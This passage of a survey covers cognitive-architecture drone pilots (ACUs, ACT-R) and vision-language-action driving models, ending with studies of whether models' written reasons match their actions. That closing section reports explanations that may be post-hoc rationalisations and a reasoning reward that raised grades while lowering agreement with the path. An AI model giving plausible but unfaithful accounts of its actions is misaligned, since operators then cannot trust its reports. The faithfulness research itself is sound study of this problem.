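Meitinger and Schulte ran a trial in which five experienced military aircrew flew the attack mission with one or three drones. Their job was to attack the target in some runs and to suppress the missile sites in others. The participants controlled their own aircraft through its autopilot. A screen showed each drone's capabilities, weapons and commitments, and participants could send a request to one drone or to the whole team. After every run, they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and answered interview questions.

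Workload stayed at an acceptable level when one person managed more than one drone, although the researchers had expected one to be the limit. It averaged 31% in the easiest configuration, 56% in the hardest and 44% in the other two. Meitinger and Schulte report that adding two drones increased workload by about as much as moving the human from attacking to suppressing missile sites.

| Human's role | One drone | Three drones |
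|---|---|---|
| Attacking the target | 31% | 44% |
| Suppressing missile sites | 44% | 56% |

They suggest that the human's role may have mattered because the drones did one job better than the other. If so, part of the workload came from making up for the drones' weaknesses, and the number of vehicles alone would be a poor guide to whether one person can supervise them.

Meitinger and Schulte conclude that cooperation between humans and ACUs works well, but they tested only five people, which is weak support for that conclusion. The trial did not compare ACUs with simpler software, so it cannot show that the ACUs' human-like organisation kept workload down. Moderate workload also does not mean that the participants understood the drones, since ignoring a drone takes little effort too.

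The interviews pointed to several improvements. The team needed a clear hierarchy, but its members should be able to depart from the leader's instructions when circumstances required it. Humans should be able to give orders both to the whole team and in more detail, and the level of automation should adjust to the situation. The drones needed to get better at completing their tasks and anticipating their teammates' actions.

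Communication was another problem, and the researchers concluded that the drones should send fewer messages and use more intuitive vocabulary. The ACUs already organised their cooperation around ideas familiar from human teams, such as commitments, proposals and requests, but this evidently did not make their messages easy enough to follow. Based on the interviews, the researchers also recommended an electronic assistant to help the human keep track of the team.

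### Drones as partners in a fighter mission

An ACU can serve as either a drone's pilot or the human's assistant. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2009) call this dual-mode cognitive automation in *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*. In one mode, the software carries out supporting tasks largely on its own, as a subordinate. In the other, it works toward the overall objective alongside the operator, for example by detecting that nobody has taken on a necessary task or that a team member has too much to do.

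Gangl and colleagues applied the idea to a single-seat fighter, whose pilot has no crew member to share the work. They treat the drones as specialised partners and compare the arrangement to surgery, where a surgeon and an anaesthetist share an objective but cannot do each other's jobs. The pilot gives the team an objective, and the ACUs decide which drone will photograph the target, suppress the missile sites or mark the target with a laser.

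The pilot still has to coordinate with the drones. The fighter should not enter hostile territory until the drones have suppressed the known threats, and a drone must keep its laser on the target while the fighter releases its bomb. An assistant displays these dependencies on a map and a timeline. If it detects a coordination problem, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does not respond within a set time, it can take over some of the work. The drones can also explain aloud what they are doing and why, unprompted or when the pilot asks.

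In early test runs by Gangl and colleagues, German Air Force pilots completed all their missions without losing a drone and rated their workload as manageable. The group then planned a larger experiment with six pilots. In the group's later experiments, also with German Air Force pilots, a simulated fighter flew with three drones, which adapted effectively to unexpected threats. The pilots found the assistant helpful and their situation awareness improved slightly, but the researchers could not show a significant increase in trust in the drones. The constant high level of automation sometimes left pilots with too little to do, and they asked to be able to give the drones specific tasks, especially in quiet periods.

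The trust result does not show that the explanations failed. If only about six pilots took part, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. More trust is also an improvement only if it matches the system's reliability, so a better test would have been whether explanations helped pilots tell good decisions from bad ones.

Leaving the pilot with little to do is a more serious problem for the design, because the pilot may be slow to notice when the drones go wrong and will then have to work out what they have been doing. The group therefore proposed letting the pilot or the assistant switch between giving the whole team an objective, giving one drone a broader goal and giving it a specific task. Pilots could then delegate more when busy and do more themselves when they had time.

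### Returning to specific tasks

The group's more recent work focuses less on the drones' reasoning and more on how people delegate tasks and how software can estimate a pilot's workload, attention or intentions. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Publikationen* lists comparisons of delegation methods from 2023 and 2024 and a 2025 evaluation of a system for inferring a helicopter pilot's intent.

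Rudnick (2024), in *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung*, studies when an operator should be able to override a drone's automation. He describes a 2016 accident in Belgium. A drone briefly lost its radio link after take-off and entered an emergency mode, and the crew could not cancel it after the link returned. A further software fault kept the drone from flying to its emergency landing point, and it continued for about 110 nautical miles until it ran out of fuel and crashed in northern France. Human input can also be dangerous. In 1999, a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone left the taxiway after someone had mistakenly programmed a taxi speed of 155 knots.

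In Rudnick's solution, the operator first gives the drone a task, such as scouting a route, and can control details only afterwards. The software turns the task into a hierarchical plan, and the operator can intervene at any level, down to individual waypoints. Because the operator has already stated the purpose, the software can help prevent mistakes.

Bundeswehr pilots tried the system in a helicopter simulator with three simulated drones. Rudnick also tested it with a real drone, which people guided from a ground station, and compared it with a version that gave them free access to every function. The restricted version contributed to better mission performance, which he credits to the flexibility of the guidance and the software's help in avoiding errors. This suggests that giving the drone information about the operator's intention can be useful even when the operator takes over part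 of the work.

Dudek considered giving drones general goals instead of specific tasks, which would have further reduced the pilot's work. He decided against it partly because drones with more freedom could be harder to follow. Several earlier studies had also found task-based guidance suitable. His concern is a design argument, not an experimental result, but it is notable because his group had built its early drones around goals. An ACU's explicit goals can explain a decision afterwards, but its actions become harder for an operator to predict as it gains more ways to reach those goals.

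In Dudek's system, a task specifies what to do, which object it concerns, when it is complete and how to carry it out. For example, a pilot might order reconnaissance of a vehicle, to end after a certain number of images. An agent fills in anything the pilot leaves out and assigns the task to a suitable drone. The drone's onboard software can still balance the task against the drone's safety, but it works only on the next unfinished task in its plan. This restriction simplifies the drone's decisions and should make its behaviour easier to follow, but it could waste opportunities. A drone that passes a building on its way to one task will not photograph it for a later one.

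A timeline shows the pilot what each drone will do and when. The drones report completed tasks and current activities, and prompt the pilot for decisions that the orders do not cover, such as whether to attack an aircraft that may be hostile. Dudek distinguishes this feedback about the drones from confirmation of the pilot's inputs and from news of events such as a new threat.

Pilots can give a drone tasks by tapping a touchscreen, making a gesture on it, speaking, or looking at an object and pressing a button. The gesture method skips the pilot's review of the new plan to save time, so the drone's behaviour changes immediately, and a mistaken gesture would also take effect immediately. The other methods let the pilot check the plan first.

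German Air Force fighter pilots tested the system in four simulator studies. Two studies tested the complete system, one tested the delegation methods, and one tested the software's ability to criticise a pilot's orders. Dudek concludes that the system is suitable for guiding several drones and that pilots benefit from a choice of methods, because the best one depends heavily on the situation.

Dudek's study of criticism addressed automation bias, in which software that proposes a solution can lead the pilot to adopt its mistakes. In his alternative, the pilot decides first, and the software then points out possible problems and suggests changes. He found that this can help pilots notice the system's errors but takes longer than choosing from the software's proposals. He therefore recommends choosing between the two approaches case by case. A pilot with seconds to respond to a missile may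 need a proposal, while one planning the next stage of a mission may have time to decide first.

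## Simulated human memory and timing in ACT-R

The Munich group copied only the parts of human thinking that help a drone act rationally. ACT-R, a cognitive architecture developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, also copies human limits. A program built on it takes about as long as a person to read a gauge or move a mouse, and it sometimes fails to recall a stored fact. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have used it to build two software pilots for simulated drones, one to study how people fly and one to work as a member of a human crew.

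### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

ACT-R consists of modules that each do one kind of work. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) lists modules for vision, movement, memory, the program's current intention, and its picture of the problem. A central set of production rules coordinates them.

Each module has a buffer that holds one chunk at a time. A chunk is a bundle of related facts, such as "object 1, type person, status unverified". The rules can test only the chunks in the buffers, not anything else in the modules. Together, the buffers are the program's working memory, which is therefore very small, whereas Soar's has no limit. To use any other fact, the program must request it from long-term memory and wait for it.

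Suppose the search drone ran on ACT-R. Its vision module places a detection in the visual buffer. One rule matches the detection and queries the memory module for whether anyone has already checked that spot. Modules work in parallel, so the vision module can examine something else in the meantime. If the result is that nobody has checked, another rule changes the drone's intention from searching to inspecting.

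Soar fires all its matching rules at once, but ACT-R fires one at a time, and by default each takes 50 milliseconds. If several match, ACT-R chooses by utility, an estimate of how useful each rule is, with some random noise added. Other timings also come from psychology. For example, ACT-R uses Fitts's law to calculate how long a mouse movement takes, which is longer for targets that are farther away or smaller. Two tasks that both need rules have to take turns, so the program slows down when it does two things at once, much as people do.

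### How a memory fades

Each chunk in long-term memory has an activation, which rises with use and falls with time. The part that depends on past use is the base-level activation, B:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here n is the number of times the program has used the chunk, t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each use, d is the rate of decay, and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers usually set d to 0.5, so a use counts for half as much once it is four times as old.

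The probability of recalling the chunk, P, depends on its activation:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s))

The threshold τ is the activation at which the program has a 50% chance of recalling a memory, s sets the amount of random noise, and e is about 2.718. With less noise, the program more reliably recalls memories above the threshold and fails to recall those below it.

Activation also determines how long a successful recall takes, T:

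T = F × e^(−A)

In this equation, A is the activation at that moment, including the noise, and F is a scaling factor in seconds. Recall is faster when activation is higher.

Suppose a ground team told the drone that a barn is empty, and the drone used this fact 2, 10 and 60 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, the three uses contribute about 0.71, 0.32 and 0.13, which add up to 1.15, so B is about 0.14. If τ is 0 and s is 0.25, the drone has a 64% chance of recalling that the barn is empty. With F at 1 second and no noise at that moment, recall would take 0.87 seconds.

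The drone then spends five minutes on something else. The three uses are now 302, 310 and 360 seconds old and contribute only 0.17 in total. B has dropped to about −1.79 and the chance of recall is below 0.1%, so the drone would almost certainly fail to recall that the barn was empty and might search it again. For an even chance of recall, it would need about 17 uses, all five minutes old.

This example leaves out context, which can raise a chunk's activation in a full ACT-R model. Seeing the barn on a map could help the model retrieve a fact about it. The settings also strongly affect the results, so modellers need to check them against how people perform the task.

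Simulated forgetting is useful in a model of the operator. If the example's settings fitted a particular operator, the model would predict that after five minutes with another drone, the operator would probably not remember that the barn was empty. A designer could then keep the barn marked as clear on the map. Researchers have also used ACT-R to model how operators come to rely on automation and to explain the decisions of other software.

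In the drone itself, an engineer could remove forgetting by setting d to 0. B would then equal ln 3, or about 1.10, however much time had passed, and the chance of recall would stay at about 99%.

If the decay stays, the drone is harder to predict. An operator may know from experience that people forget things they haven't thought about for a while, but to apply this to the drone, the operator would need to know when it last used each fact. Even with the complete record, the operator could say only that the drone had a 64% chance of recalling the barn, because recall also depends on random noise. A faithful explanation of a second search would have to include the drone's failure to recall the first report. "The barn had not been checked" would sound more sensible, but it would be false.

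### A simulated Predator pilot

The Predator is a large military drone that pilots fly from a ground station. In *Comparing Three Variants of a Computational Process Model of Basic Aircraft Maneuvering* (2003), Ball, Gluck and colleagues described an ACT-R program that flew it in a simulator. They wanted a stand-in for human pilots that would show how knowledge and habits affect performance, and wrote that they were "not creating an autopilot."

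The simulator used a model of the aircraft's flight that the Air Force had also used to train Predator pilots. The program had to fly seven manoeuvres by instruments alone, changing speed, heading or altitude at a constant rate. In the first, it slowed from 67 to 62 knots over 60 seconds while holding its altitude and heading. In the last, it had 90 seconds to descend 300 feet, speed up by 5 knots and turn 270 degrees to the left.

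Pilots can watch two kinds of instrument. Control indicators show what the pilot has set, such as the aircraft's pitch and engine speed. Performance indicators, such as airspeed and altitude, show the result after a delay. Expert pilots know that a pitch of 3 degrees and an engine speed of 4,300 rpm will keep the aircraft level at 67 knots, so they can set those values directly. Novices have to rely on the performance indicators, and often overcorrect because they don't wait for the first correction to take effect. They then have to correct in the opposite direction.

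The program flew by repeating a cycle that took between half a second and one second. It chose an instrument, found it on the screen and read it, then recalled the target value and compared it with the reading. If the difference was large enough, it adjusted a control. To choose the next instrument, it retrieved one of several possible "intentions" from memory. Noise in their activation meant that the instrument it looked at varied from one cycle to the next. An expert had advised the researchers on which instruments could follow which.

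Ball and colleagues set the recall threshold at 1. With that threshold and the other settings unchanged, two seconds after last using the fact that the barn was empty, the search drone would have had only a 3% chance of recalling it. The simulated pilot did not forget where its instruments were, because the researchers gave those memories the level of activation they expected in an expert.

Some of the program's human limits came from its developers rather than from ACT-R. Modellers usually restrict a chunk to three to five facts, but flying required more, so the developers gave the program a much larger goal chunk and wrote rules that made only a few of the chunk's entries available at once. After reading the airspeed, for example, the program could use that figure, but it had to look at the altimeter again or recall the altitude. This imitates a pilot's attention reasonably well, but where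 the developers supplied the limit themselves, the program's behaviour is weaker evidence for ACT-R as a theory of the mind.

The researchers compared three variants of the program:

| Variant | Knowledge | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| P | Desired performance and bank angle only | Scans the instruments |
| CP | Also knows the right control settings | Scans the instruments |
| CFP | Also knows the right control settings | Stays on a control indicator until it is correct, then resumes scanning |

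Each variant flew every manoeuvre 20 times. CP did better than P on six of the seven manoeuvres, and CFP did better than CP on five. If the variants behave enough like people, this suggests that pilots should learn the control settings and make sure each one is right before moving on.

To check this, Ball and colleagues compared CP and CFP with seven expert pilots. CFP's average score fell within the experts' 95% confidence interval on five manoeuvres. CFP did better than the experts on the first manoeuvre and worse on the fifth. CP did worse than the experts on six manoeuvres. The researchers did not compare P with people, partly because novices' performance varies so much from one trial to the next.

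CFP's scores match the experts' fairly well, but the test was lenient. An average from only seven pilots is uncertain, so the confidence interval is wide and easy to fall inside. The two sets of scores are also not strictly comparable, because the experts' came only from trials they had passed, while the program's came from all its trials. This difference counted against CFP, which may have flown better than the comparison suggests. The experts also seemed to improve with practice, which the program could not do.

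In early recordings of two experts on the first three manoeuvres, CP matched the pilots' eye movements more closely than CFP, the variant that flew most like the experts. CFP looked at the control indicators more than the two pilots did. One of them hardly ever looked at the engine speed. Ball and colleagues suggest that this pilot may have relied on the feel of the throttle, which ACT-R could not simulate. Two pilots are too few to establish how experts scan their instruments.

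### A software pilot in a human crew

Ball also worked on a more ambitious ACT-R pilot, the "synthetic teammate", which flew a simulated drone with two people. Myers (2016), in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates*, explains that it was meant to replace a missing crew member in training. The developers wanted it to make mistakes and take time as a person would, because trainees who practise with a perfect partner will expect perfection from real colleagues.

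The crew's job was to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about each target. The pilot controlled the aircraft and agreed on a suitable speed and altitude with the photographer. The photographer then took the picture and told the others whether it was good. They communicated only by text chat, so each photograph depended on the right messages arriving in time.

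The pilot had about 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and its developers modelled even small tasks in detail. To select the next destination, for instance, it had to step forwards or backwards through 109 waypoints in alphabetical order. It compared two names letter by letter until it found a difference, such as the last letters of BEO and BEP, then recalled the parts of the alphabet that contained those letters, whereas an ordinary program would compare the names directly. The developers divided the alphabet into these parts according to the phrasing of the children's alphabet song.

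The simulated pilot could not read a message and operate its controls at the same time, because both tasks needed the production rules. This gives a trainee realistic experience of working with a busy colleague.

Cooke and colleagues tested the pilot with students at Arizona State University. Ten crews had the ACT-R pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

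| Pilot | Crew's mission score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets | Status updates | Repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | 293 | 608 | 820 | 14.9 | 0.71 |
| Inexperienced human | 249 | 765 | 866 | 19.3 | 0.47 |
| Experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 | 25.5 | 0.41 |

The crews with the ACT-R pilot did about as well on the missions as those with an inexperienced human pilot. Neither the crews' scores nor the overall scores of the navigators or photographers differed significantly. Myers concludes that the software can replace a person without making training less effective. But with only ten crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference. McNeese, Demir and colleagues are more cautious in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), and conclude that such software still needs to get better at working in a team.

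The pilot's scores support their caution. It had scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple software in the other two roles, better than the average human pilot in the experiment, but it scored 608 with people. Its scores also varied about three times as much as those of the inexperienced humans, which suggests that some missions went very badly. In four missions, it stopped interacting with its crew even when they sent clear messages on time, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. Its performance declined from the first mission to the fourth, while the inexperienced humans improved.

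### Passing on information before anyone asks

In earlier experiments with all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues found that people asked for less information and volunteered more as they gained experience. The crews with the ACT-R pilot did not change in this way. They sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. The novice human crews roughly halved their questions about each other's status, from 14.2 on the first mission to 7.4 on the last, while the crews with the ACT-R pilot stayed between 5 and 6.

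Cooke and colleagues see this as a sign of immature coordination. The steady number of questions is weak evidence of this, since these crews asked fewer questions from the start and had less room to cut back. The low number of updates and the repeated requests are more convincing. However, the figures cover messages from the whole crew, so they do not show how much of the problem came from the pilot.

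The pilot's design probably explains this. Its conversation software used rules about obligations, such as having to answer a question. Such rules help a pilot respond, but to volunteer information at the right time, it also needs to represent what the photographer is doing and will need next. The ACT-R pilot had detailed models of its own memory and hand movements but little information about its teammates' tasks.

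Participants also had to adapt their language to the pilot, which could handle some spelling mistakes and badly formed sentences but had trouble with the range of English they might use. The researchers therefore gave them a template for their messages, much as TacAir-Soar relied on templates for its radio calls.

The experimenter's crews did best, which suggests that exchanging information at the right time matters a lot in this task. An engineer could program such a schedule without modelling human memory. But the experimenter was also a skilled person who could understand any message, so the results do not show how much the script achieved by itself.

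Some of the crews' behaviour may also have come from their beliefs about the pilot. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, the pilot was always human, but the researchers told half the crews that it was software. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reports a preliminary impression that people ignored the supposed software and wrote to it more tersely. In later results, however, people who had been told that the pilot was software rated it more highly as a teammate and reported less workload by the final mission. They also made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other crews, though the overall difference was not statistically significant.

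The deception may not have worked on everyone. When the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had suspected that the pilot was human, 90% of those in the "software" crews said yes, although the question may have prompted that answer. Still, the difference in ratings suggests that the label alone can change how people respond to a pilot. A fairer test of the ACT-R pilot would compare it with a human pilot whom the crew also believed to be software and addressed through the same template.

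The synthetic teammate took more than a decade to build and cost millions of dollars. Myers estimates that the savings from replacing one of the three crew members would probably take over a decade to cover that cost. He therefore asks which parts of such a program need to closely resemble human thinking and which could be simpler. For example, a trainee might benefit from a synthetic pilot that takes a realistic time to reply, but would probably not notice how it recalled the alphabet.

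### Human-like memory on robots

ACT-R/E, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, extends ACT-R to robots that sense and move through the physical world. Its developers also use it to model the people who work with a robot. A robot with such a model might predict that a colleague has forgotten something and offer a reminder. In that case, the simulated forgetting represents the colleague's memory, and the robot can keep its own records intact.

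The US Army Research Laboratory has used another cognitive system, SS-RICS, to control a small robot. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe a task in which the robot had to find the back door of a building. The robot stored a stream of past experiences and separated "boring" ones, in which little changed, from "novel" ones. It built a map that led to the door by remembering where boring experiences gave way to novel ones, much as a person walking around the building might remember the corner and forget most of the wall.

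Barnes and colleagues give two reasons for using cognitive models in robots. The human brain already works well in complicated surroundings, and a robot that represents the world as people do should be able to exchange information with them more easily. But they do not think robots should depend on cognitive models alone, since the Army has also successfully used conventional mapping algorithms to search for objects in unsafe buildings. They argue that a robot must translate its knowledge into a form its operator can understand, whatever method it uses.

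## Learned models that reason in words

A vision-language-action model learns from examples, whereas developers wrote the rules of the Soar, COSA and ACT-R pilots by hand. The model is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs movements for the vehicle. Some of these models also write a short reason before they act, for example that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross. An operator can read that far more easily than a trace of production rules. But the pedestrian may not be why the car slowed, and researchers have only recently begun to test on vehicles whether the reasons a model writes are the real causes of its actions.

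### From camera images to flight

*VLA-AN* (2025), which describes a drone that follows written instructions, defines the basic operation in one line:

aₜ = π(L, Cₜ, Dₜ)

At each moment, the network takes an instruction, a colour image and a depth image, and returns an action. It keeps no list of beliefs or goals that anyone could inspect. If it detects a tree, that information exists only as a pattern in the numbers passed between its layers.

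Such a network can now run on the drone itself. The model in *OpenFlyV2* (2026) plans 12 waypoints at a time and updates them ten times a second on a small onboard computer, which is fast enough for steering. Its training data included about 70,000 simulated flights and no real ones. On a real quadrotor, it reached its goal in 48% of attempts across four environments.

*FlightGPT* (2025) adds written reasoning. Its model reads the instruction, writes a structured argument about where the target must be and predicts its location. The system then simulates possible paths, chooses its next actions and repeats the process until it decides to stop or runs out of attempts. The developers first trained the model to imitate arguments from a stronger language model. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, with separate rewards for the right location, the intermediate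 reasoning and keeping to the required format.

The predicted location is useful to an operator, who could check it on a map before the drone arrives. The written reasoning before it is harder to check, because a model can learn to find the right building and to write a sensible paragraph about buildings without using the paragraph in its search.

### A car that writes its reason first

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's driving model produces both text and movement. Suppose a car is approaching construction barriers that block the left side of its lane. The language part of the model receives the last two seconds of images from two front cameras, along with a record of the car's recent motion. It then writes a reason about 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), saying that the car is nudging right to avoid the barriers.

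A second network, the action expert, then produces the path. It chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each of 64 steps, every step lasting a tenth of a second. The new speed v′ and heading θ′ after one step follow from the old ones:

v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + κvΔt + ½κaΔt²

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a bend with a radius of 50 metres slows to 9.8 metres per second and turns by about 1.1 degrees in one time step. To find the 64 pairs of values, the action expert starts with random numbers and shifts them toward a plausible path in about five rounds. It learned to do this from real drivers' paths that the researchers mixed with noise.

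The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card, including 70 to write the reason. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about one metre in those 70 milliseconds. The total is just within the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA treats as the limit for driving. The model has driven a test car through city streets without human intervention.

NVIDIA trained its models on data from 80,000 hours of driving. To teach them to give reasons, it used 700,000 short clips, each with a written explanation. Human annotators watched two seconds of video and marked anything that might affect the driver's next decision. Then they watched the following six seconds, picked the decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list, and wrote a reason that referred only to what they had already marked. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled most of the clips by a similar procedure.

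This method keeps the explanations from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. They are still an observer's account, because nobody asked the drivers why they braked. The model therefore learns to imitate the driver's actions and the observer's explanations, but this stage of training does not require the explanations to produce the actions.

### Better explanations that match the driving less

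NVIDIA noticed the same weakness and used reinforcement learning to correct it. One reward came from another language model, which graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. A second reward went to outputs in which the stated decision agreed with the planned path, according to a set of fixed rules. A third penalised unsafe paths. The company tried these on a small version of the model:

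| Training | Grade for reasoning | Agreement with path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations got better grades but agreed with the car's path less often. An operator reading them would have trusted a less accurate account more. The agreement reward reversed this, and path error fell too. But agreement doesn't prove that the text guides the car, because the model can separately derive the words "nudge right" and a path to the right from the same image of the barriers.

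NVIDIA provides better evidence that learning to give reasons improves driving. It compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same clips without the explanations. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the version with reasoning left the road in 11% and the other in 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error, and the distance driven between events that were the car's own fault hardly changed. On difficult recorded scenes, the error in the predicted path was 0.87 metres with reasoning and 0.99 metres without.

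Even the clearest of these gains could come from training rather than from the sentence the model writes while driving. Learning to name the barriers may have made the network more responsive to them, and that benefit would remain even if the text had no influence on the path.

### Fast and slow designs

Psychologists who hold dual-process theories distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Vehicle designers have used this distinction to deal with the delay that language models cause. A quick controller can keep a search drone clear of the trees while a slower language model assesses whether a red hat on the ground belongs to the missing person.

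According to *UAV-CodeAgents* (2025), the 2025 system CognitiveDrone has two tiers of this kind, a vision-language-action model and a separate reasoning module, and succeeded in 77.2% of tasks such as recognising particular people and reasoning about symbols. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) finds a similar division across recent drone research, in which vision-language models make high-level plans and vision-language-action models control movement directly.

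Cars have comparable designs. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driving model DriveVLM had an average path error of 0.40 metres when it planned in language and 0.31 metres in a dual-system version. Another model, AdaThinkDrive, uses a single network trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning only when a scene is hard enough to justify it. Skipping the text in easy scenes saves time but leaves the operator with no reasoning to read.

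Timing also limits what an operator can learn from the text. If the quick controller swerves before the slow reasoner finishes its sentence, that sentence cannot have caused the swerve, and by the time it appears the vehicle may be reacting to something else. Tang and colleagues describe a model that replaces most of the written reasoning with a few internal codes. It scored slightly higher than a version that wrote out its reasoning (88.84 against 88.29 on the same driving test) and took 4.46 seconds instead of 6.58. Designers who care mainly about driving performance therefore have a reason to give up readable text.

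Many of these systems imitate recorded human driving, so they arguably model human thinking in the weakest of the three senses, that the behaviour looks human. The split into fast and slow parts is a loose claim about internal organisation, because engineers would separate a slow planner from a fast controller even if people did not think that way. The Munich group's ACUs already combined stored procedures with slower planning from goals. *FineCog-Nav* (2026) uses more terms from psychology, giving a drone separate modules for attention, memory, imagination and decision-making. Each is built on language or vision-language models, and the module called "imagination" need not work as human imagination does.

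To claim that the software models human thinking in the strictest sense, designers would have to show that it switches to slow reasoning in the same situations as people, and that it makes the same mistakes as people when it doesn't switch. Path errors, driving scores and delays do not measure either of these.

### Changing the text to see whether the car responds

Tang and colleagues call the main danger post-hoc rationalisation, in which the text looks like reasoning but a separate part of the system has produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for ruling this out. Researchers can judge behavioural faithfulness from the text and actions they observe. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that camera input can affect the action only through the text the model writes, and researchers can establish this only by interfering with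 that text.

Alpamayo does not meet the stricter standard because its action expert has access to more than the written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the expert also has access to everything else the language part has processed, including the images and the car's recent motion. The barriers can therefore affect the path directly, not only through the sentence about them. A car that did meet this standard would probably drive badly, since 40 tokens cannot give the exact position of every kerb and cyclist. It is more reasonable to require that the stated decision influence the path and that the stated cause be one of the real causes.

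In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four driving models. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan its path from the edited text and the original images. In some runs they deleted the text. In others they negated the decision with a fixed template, pasted in a decision from another scene, or had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right".

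Any change in wording can shift the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures are average shifts in metres, and a value near zero means the edit had about the same effect as a paraphrase.

| Model and test set | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
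|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Deleting the written reasoning changed the paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did. Rewriting the decision in the text changed ORION's path no more than paraphrasing it did. ORION's design helps explain this, because its planner receives an internal signal from the language model instead of the written words. Another model, OmniDrive, had to be left out because its planner does not use the reasoning at all, so its explanations cannot be the cause of its driving, even when they sound sensible.

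Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, did respond to the meaning of its text. All three changes to the decision moved its path by roughly half a metre or more, while deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. The images apparently provided most of the necessary information, but a wrong sentence could still make the path worse.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving, because even the largest of these effects was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But that is a severe comparison, and rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision still moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. However, they measured only how far the path moved, not whether it followed the new text.

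Another difficulty with the test is that the edited text contradicts what the cameras show. If someone changes the reason to say that the road is clear while a pedestrian is standing in it, a safe car should keep braking, so a weak response to the edit may be good driving. An operator who takes the sentence as the car's reason for braking is still misled, because the car would have braked whatever the sentence said.

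### Removing the object that the text names

The opposite test changes the scene and does not constrain what the model writes. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase objects that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every relevant camera frame, along with their shadows and reflections. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, then ran the models again.

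The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which suggests that they were based on the models' input. The paths did not always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

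This test can catch a reason that the model made up, but not one that it left out. To find omitted reasons, researchers would have to erase objects the text does not mention and see whether the path changes. If a car slows for a cyclist but always explains that it is slowing for a traffic light, erasing only the traffic light would never reveal that the cyclist affected the decision.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited explanations described the paths correctly. On the DriveLM scenes, AutoVLA went to the side it had named in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about what chance would produce. AutoVLA's text was a good guide to where the car would go, although the editing test had shown that changing the text's content had little effect on the path. That may be enough for an operator who only wants a forecast, but the forecast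 will fail without warning when the text and the path stop depending on the same evidence.

The two Alpamayo models may have done better than their result suggests. The researchers judged direction by where the path ended, but NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary movement to one side. A car that nudges left around a truck and returns to the middle of its lane has followed its stated plan, yet if the road bends right, its path will end on the right. AutoVLA's leftward and rightward paths ended about seven metres apart, so its stated manoeuvres were probably turns, which are much easier to score. A fairer test would compare the car's position with its lane during the manoeuvre.

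### Models that can explain a scene and models that can drive

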